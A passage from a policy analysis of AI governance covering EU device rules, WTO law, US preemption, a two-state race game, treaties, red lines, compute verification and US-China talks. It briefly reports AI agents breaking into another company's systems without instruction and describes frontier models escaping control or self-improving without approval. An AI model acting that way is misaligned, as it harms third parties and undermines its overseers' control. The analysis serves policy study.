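The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Until the Commission acts, the company must satisfy both laws. MedTech Europe, an industry association, wanted a single procedure under device law and complained that industrial AI had won an exemption while medical devices had not (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). It has a good case against duplicate paperwork, but device law concentrates on clinical safety and performance, so a single procedure would need added checks for discrimination.

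In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably have to clear the software before sale. In South Korea, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety would have to approve it, and the AI Basic Act adds duties on explanation and human oversight.

Medical-device regulators already share some standards and audits. The United States, the EU and South Korea all build on ISO 13485, a standard for device makers' quality systems, which the FDA incorporated into its own rules in February 2026. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer serves regulators in the United States, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan. South Korea is an affiliate and can use the audit reports, while the EU is only an observer. In January 2025, an international forum to which all three belong published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is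 to keep test data separate from training data.

| Evidence | Can the company reuse it? | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system | Mostly, through ISO 13485 | Add the AI Act's requirements for the EU |
| Records of how it designed and tested the software | Mostly | Reorganise them for each authority |
| Accuracy in Korean hospitals | As supporting evidence | Show that the results hold for local patients |
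| Bias tests | The methods, but only some results | Test the relevant local groups and justify any gaps |
| Approval or certificate | No | Obtain each authority's own decision |

Local tests are expensive but useful. Suppose the software catches 90% of urgent cases in Busan. American hospitals see different patients and record symptoms differently, so the rate there could be lower. To estimate it to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, the company needs about 385 urgent cases. If one arrival in ten is urgent, it must test the software on about 3,850 patients. Measuring the rate separately in two equally large groups would take about twice as many. Regulators would learn much less from repeating the audit of the company's quality system, so the EU would lose little safety by accepting the shared audit more fully.

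### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization rules limit how much precaution a country can apply to imports. The strictest are in the 1995 SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. Under it, a country must base its restrictions on scientific evidence and a risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 permits a provisional measure based on the information available. The country must then look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

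The European ban on hormone-treated beef failed this test. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. It accepted that Article 5.7 reflects the precautionary principle, but held that the principle did not override the duty to assess the risk. The EU had not relied on Article 5.7, because it did not regard its ban as provisional. It did not lift the ban after the ruling, and in 1999 the United States imposed 100% duties on about $117 million a year of European goods. Under a 2009 deal, the EU kept the ban but opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle.

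The SPS Agreement does not cover hiring software or chatbots. A separate WTO agreement on technical barriers covers rules for goods, such as a scanner with built-in AI. It has no special rule for provisional measures and does not generally require rules to be based on a risk assessment. Under it, technical rules must restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate aim such as safety, and must generally be based on relevant international standards. A trading partner could therefore complain that Europe had disregarded ISO/IEC 42001, and Europe could answer that the standard does not achieve the Act's aims.

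An AI model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service than a good, so the WTO's services agreement probably applies. Many of the agreement's duties bind a country only in sectors it has promised to open. Most of these promises predate modern AI, but they can still cover it. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body found that an American promise on recreational services covered online gambling, which the United States said it had never intended. Countries can justify restrictions that are necessary to protect health or public order, and they have wide latitude to restrict trade to protect their essential security.

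WTO law therefore leaves more room for precaution about AI services than about beef. WTO rules are also harder to enforce now, because the Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019. Newer trade agreements can restrict AI rules more. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale, though a regulator can require it for a specific investigation. That exception suits an inquiry after an accident better than a routine check before release.

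### Federal preemption in the United States

A national government can impose common rules on its states. In the United States, for example, federal law can preempt, or override, state law. Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, and President Trump has demanded a single federal standard instead.

No federal statute has yet created a national AI standard in the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts so far. In December 2025 an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It argued that states should not regulate AI development,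 because such development is inherently interstate, but should keep general laws that protect children (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. Its claim about the president is well supported, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Whether the commission's theory holds depends on how courts read existing federal law.

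Pressure may have led Colorado to replace its 2024 law on AI discrimination, even though the legal authority to force the change was doubtful. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law, and the Justice Department joined the case, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. In May, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based on notice. EPIC says the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit was probably not the only cause, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law.

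Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have become narrower. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but harmful overall because its preemption was so sweeping. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act of July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. It was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

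Trahan's November revision instead proposes "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws survive even if the federal law is weak. Companies would get less uniform rules, and someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. For instance, a state might require incident reports within 72 hours but from fewer companies than the federal law covers.

Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will need support from both parties. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though a federal standard could follow.

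### When is it worth letting rules differ?

Different rules let governments learn from one another. If Colorado requires only notice while another state requires bias tests, researchers can compare how hiring software treats applicants in each. A single national rule prevents that comparison and spreads any mistake to the whole country. But different rules also duplicate work, which burdens small firms most. If each state's paperwork cost the Lyon company €20,000, the paperwork for ten states would cost €200,000, or 5% of its €4 million turnover.

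States can also align their laws without the federal government forcing them to. New York, for example, rewrote its RAISE Act to match California's law when that law had been in force for less than three months. That was too soon to know whether California's law worked, so by making their rules uniform, the two states lost much of the chance to learn from comparing different approaches.

Letting states experiment with different rules is most useful when harm is measurable and stays mostly where the rule applies, as with hiring software or a hospital's triage system. It is much riskier for frontier models, because a model that escapes from a laboratory in a state with lenient rules can break into computers anywhere. For these models, a common minimum that states may exceed is safer than 50 unrelated sets of rules or a federal limit on how strict states can be. States could still compare different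 reporting deadlines, audits and fines above the minimum.

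## Can states agree on common limits for dangers that cross borders?

No legislature can set a common minimum for the United States and China, as Congress could for the 50 American states. If France restricts its own frontier models, the protection is only partial, because criminals can still attack a hospital in Lyon with a model whose weights a developer published on another continent. If the restrictions also leave a country behind its rivals, its government may decide that partial protection isn't worth it.

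### A game with two states

Suppose two states each choose either to be cautious or to race for the most capable AI. If only one races, it gains 10 from leading and the other loses 15 from falling behind. If both make the same choice, neither leads. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if both are cautious, *p* if one races and 2*p* if both race. Each state would lose 100 if one happened. These numbers are invented.

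If its rival is cautious, a state expects 10 − 100*p* from racing and 0 from caution, so racing is better when *p* is below 0.10. If its rival is racing, the state expects −200*p* from racing and −15 − 100*p* from caution, so racing is better when *p* is below 0.15. The table gives one state's expected result for three values of *p*.

| *p* | Both cautious | It races alone | It is cautious alone | Both race | Best choice |
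|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 | −20 | −10 | Race |
| 0.12 | 0 | −2 | −27 | −24 | Do what the other does |
| 0.20 | 0 | −10 | −35 | −40 | Be cautious |

At 0.05, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and expect to lose 10, although they would expect to lose nothing if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If only one state held back, it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% but double its own expected loss.

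At 0.12, each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Each will hold back if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to do the same. At 0.20, the race is so dangerous that each holds back without any agreement.

Governments act on the probability they believe, so scientists can change what governments do by changing their estimates. If one government puts *p* at 0.20 and its rival puts it at 0.05, the first holds back and the second races. Research that persuaded both of the higher figure would end the race without a treaty, but if it persuaded them of the lower one, both would race, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Scientific consensus is therefore enough on its own only if the danger turns out to be large.

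Between 0.10 and 0.15, verification is enough, because a state that can see its rival holding back does not want to race. Below 0.10, a state would exploit a rival it knew to be cautious, so there also has to be a penalty for cheating, the simplest being that the other state starts racing too. Inspections have to be better when governments believe the race is less dangerous. At 0.05, a state that cheats gains 5 if its rival does not notice in time and loses 10 if the rival notices and joins in, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection is above one in three. At 0.01, inspectors would have to catch more than 82% of cheating.

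States could also make the race less rewarding by agreeing to share the benefits of AI. If a state then gained only 4 by leading and lost only 6 by falling behind, caution would always be the better choice above a probability of 0.06.

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, although companies build the AI systems. It leaves out the medicines and other benefits that both states delay by going slowly. It also assumes that joint caution removes the danger completely, but a third state that raced would bring it back. The results are also sensitive to how much a state expects to lose by falling behind. A government that feared military defeat might put this loss at 50 instead of 15. It would then match a racing rival at any *p* below 0.50, even when racing together made a catastrophe almost certain.

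### What states have agreed so far

The existing international agreements on AI cover many countries, but none sets a limit on what a frontier model may do.

| | Who is bound? | To do what? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Nobody yet; later, the states that ratify it | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each state, which reports to a conference of the parties |
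| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Assess the evidence and discuss policy | Nobody |
| AI summits | Nobody legally | Keep to joint declarations and companies' promises | Nobody officially |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nobody legally | Develop and compare methods of testing | The institutes themselves |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Companies that volunteer | Follow a code of conduct and report on it | Nobody independent |

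The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Albania was the latest to sign, in June (Council of Europe, 2026).

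Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May 2026. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. If all four came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

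Its exemptions cover much of what matters in the two-state game. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover a test in which AI agents break into another company's computers, but each government would decide for itself whether it did.

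States can also choose how to deal with private companies. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to them through the AI Act, so the convention adds few new duties for European developers. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Each party must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but the convention doesn't name any. Druzin and colleagues point out that it also doesn't specifically address the risk of extinction.

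The UN can bring in countries that the convention leaves out. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. According to a Xinhua report from July 2026, the panel has since warned that rapid, uncontrolled, large-scale deployment carries huge risks, and governments held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva that month. Neither body can give orders to governments or companies. The panel would contribute most by producing a risk estimate that both Washington and Beijing accept, which the game suggests could matter a great deal. This will be difficult without access to the tests that companies keep private.

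The AI summits came closer to setting a limit. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, more than two dozen governments promised to work out thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They meant to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Governments did not agree on thresholds there, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final statement. The 2026 summit in New Delhi focused more on access to AI and its benefits.

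The network of AI safety institutes does the most practical work. Nine countries and the EU founded it in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model. In December 2025 it changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Shared methods would help inspectors under any future treaty, because two governments cannot agree that a model has crossed a limit if they measure its abilities differently. But China is not a member, so the network cannot yet provide measurements that both leading AI powers trust.

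The Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023, addresses companies directly. Its code of conduct has eleven points, including identifying risks throughout a system's life and reporting what the system can and cannot do. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish answers to a standard OECD questionnaire. This makes their practices easier to compare, but nobody verifies the answers and a company can decline to answer.

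### Does international law already require precaution?

If states already had a duty to guard against extinction from AI, campaigners would not have to wait for a new treaty. This is the case that Druzin and colleagues make. Their argument has four steps:

- AI might cause human extinction, and nobody can show that the probability is zero.
- The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty containing it.
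- The principle now covers any threat to humanity's existence, and not only threats to the environment.
- Under the right to life, states must protect people from threats as well as refrain from killing them. Read together with precaution, this duty extends to threats that science has not yet established.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because international courts have moved towards precaution without accepting it as a free-standing duty. In 2010, in a dispute over a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty between the two countries, but that it did not reverse the burden of proof. The following year, a chamber of the UN's law of the sea tribunal saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. The WTO's Appellate Body had earlier declined, in the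 beef hormones case, to decide whether precaution had become customary law. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting states' duties. Druzin and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours "remain debated".

The third step has even less support, because these cases were about rivers, the seabed, food and the climate. EU judges did extend precaution to public health, but they were interpreting the EU's own treaties. Human rights law offers better support. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that, to protect life, states must act on plausible signs of serious and irreversible environmental damage, even without scientific certainty. This reasoning is very close to the argument about AI, but the court applied it only to the environment.

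Defenders of the argument can reply that people protect rivers and the climate largely for the sake of human life, so it would be odd for precaution to cover a polluted river but not human extinction. This is persuasive in principle, but international courts apply the rules that states have accepted, and states wrote a treaty on AI that exempts defence and sets no rule on extinction.

The two leading AI powers also have different obligations under the main UN treaty that protects the right to life. China has signed but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but has long maintained that it does not apply outside American territory, where most of the people an American model might endanger live.

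Even if a court accepted all four steps, it would probably find only a duty to take reasonable care. The United States could cite its testing of models' hacking abilities as evidence of such care, and China its reviews before launch, without either having to accept a common limit. The argument is more useful as a reason for the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. The opinion would not be binding, but it could give governments a shared text to cite and make it harder for them to treat extinction risk as nobody's legal responsibility.

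### Red lines

A red line is a limit that developers may not cross, whatever the expected benefit. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed several red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, take steps to increase its power unduly, help to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or persistently mislead its makers. The following year, campaigners called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Humanity's Fate Can't Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025). Governments have not agreed on a treaty, and the deadline is weeks away.

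Red lines are attractive because they require states to give up little. Banning models that help amateurs make nerve gas would deprive few people of anything they value, so it comes closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions for maximin than banning all frontier development does. Governments that disagree about privacy or free speech might still accept this narrower ban.

Most of the proposed lines describe behaviour, which inspectors can observe only after a system has misbehaved. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they arguably crossed the line on cyberattacks, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. A treaty would have to specify whether that counts as a breach by the company, by the United States or by nobody. The line on self-improvement is also hard to apply. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its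 next model to be "fully self-training". If an engineer approves the plan once and the model does the rest, it is unclear whether a human has approved each improvement.

Treaty drafters can avoid some of these questions by limiting the inputs to training, such as computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to be lethal, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the ban would cover ordinary commercial models as well as superintelligence. A milder treaty could let states train large models if they met common standards for containment and testing and reported incidents to one another.

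The milder treaty looks more realistic. In the game, governments that shared MIRI's view of how dangerous the race is would hold back even without a treaty. A treaty is needed most when governments believe the danger is smaller, but such governments will not accept a limit that shuts down most of the industry. MIRI could answer that a mild treaty might not prevent the catastrophe. That objection is serious if MIRI's estimate of the danger is right, and only better evidence about the danger can settle it.

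### How inspectors could check

A treaty without inspections may not last. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system for verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

Training a large model is easier to detect than growing bacteria. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and South Korea, would need about 32,000 chips for three months if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as some 35,000 homes. Satellites can detect a data center that large and its cooling systems. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could also keep a register of who owns them.

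Inspectors who find a data centre still need to learn what its chips are doing, because one that trains a forbidden model can look much like one that answers customers' questions. The operator could give inspectors a record of its work, including copies of the model saved at regular intervals, and the inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts to see whether they get the same result. If the operator had falsified 1% of the record, checking 100 parts would expose the fraud about 63% of the time, and checking 300 would expose it about 95% of the time. The inspectors would need secure equipment, because the records would also be valuable to a rival's spies.

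This method works for computers that a state has declared. Hidden computers are a bigger problem, which grows as training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After two years, the same model would need about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts, which a state could hide inside an ordinary industrial site. States would then have to lower the limits on computation regularly, which would affect more and more harmless work.

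Even so, inspections need not be perfect. At a *p* of 0.05, a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat was enough to deter cheating, and chip registers, satellites and whistleblowers together might plausibly provide that chance for the largest training runs. They would be much less useful for finding a small team that removes the safeguards from an existing model. Verification is therefore more promising for a treaty on building frontier models than for one on misusing them.

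### Signals from Washington and Beijing

Any such treaty depends mainly on the United States and China. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US,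 China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", it says, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. It concludes that no country can control such risks alone. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

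The essay is good evidence that people close to China's leadership may discuss loss of control openly. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also describes policymakers preparing for the same risks that American researchers warn about. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites a Chinese safety framework which says that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements by Chinese leaders, including a call to ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur.

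The *Qiushi* essay is much weaker evidence that China would accept limits. It does not ask anyone to slow down, and readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than policy. It mentions red lines but does not specify them. It also rejects a single regulatory model for all countries and blames one-sided export controls for destroying trust. It recommends starting with less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

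Starting with easy projects makes sense if the obstacle is mistrust. In the middle range of the game, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival probably will too, and officials who have worked with their counterparts may find it easier to believe that the other side will hold back. But neither government would learn what is happening in the other's AI laboratories by running a joint flood-warning system. A shared record of AI incidents would be more useful because it would give both governments evidence about how dangerous the technology is.

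Washington has sent mixed signals. When Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one example Bessent gave, that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI.

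That promise builds on the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is easier to keep than a limit on frontier models, because neither government wants a machine to start a war and neither loses much by keeping a person in charge. But nobody has announced how either side would check the other's compliance, and the wording might still allow software that recommends targets faster than officers can assess them.

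Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on the day *Qiushi* published its essay. A government can pursue both a lead and a safety agreement, but each step towards the lead gives the other side a reason to doubt the agreement.

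Unofficial contacts have gone into more detail. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes talks between Chinese and American experts on loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. The experts have worked on common definitions and on ways to build confidence. The work is slow, but the new incident channel needs such definitions. Officials have not published which events a government must report, how quickly, or whether a break-in during a company's private tests would count. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could settle those points there without agreeing on a treaty.
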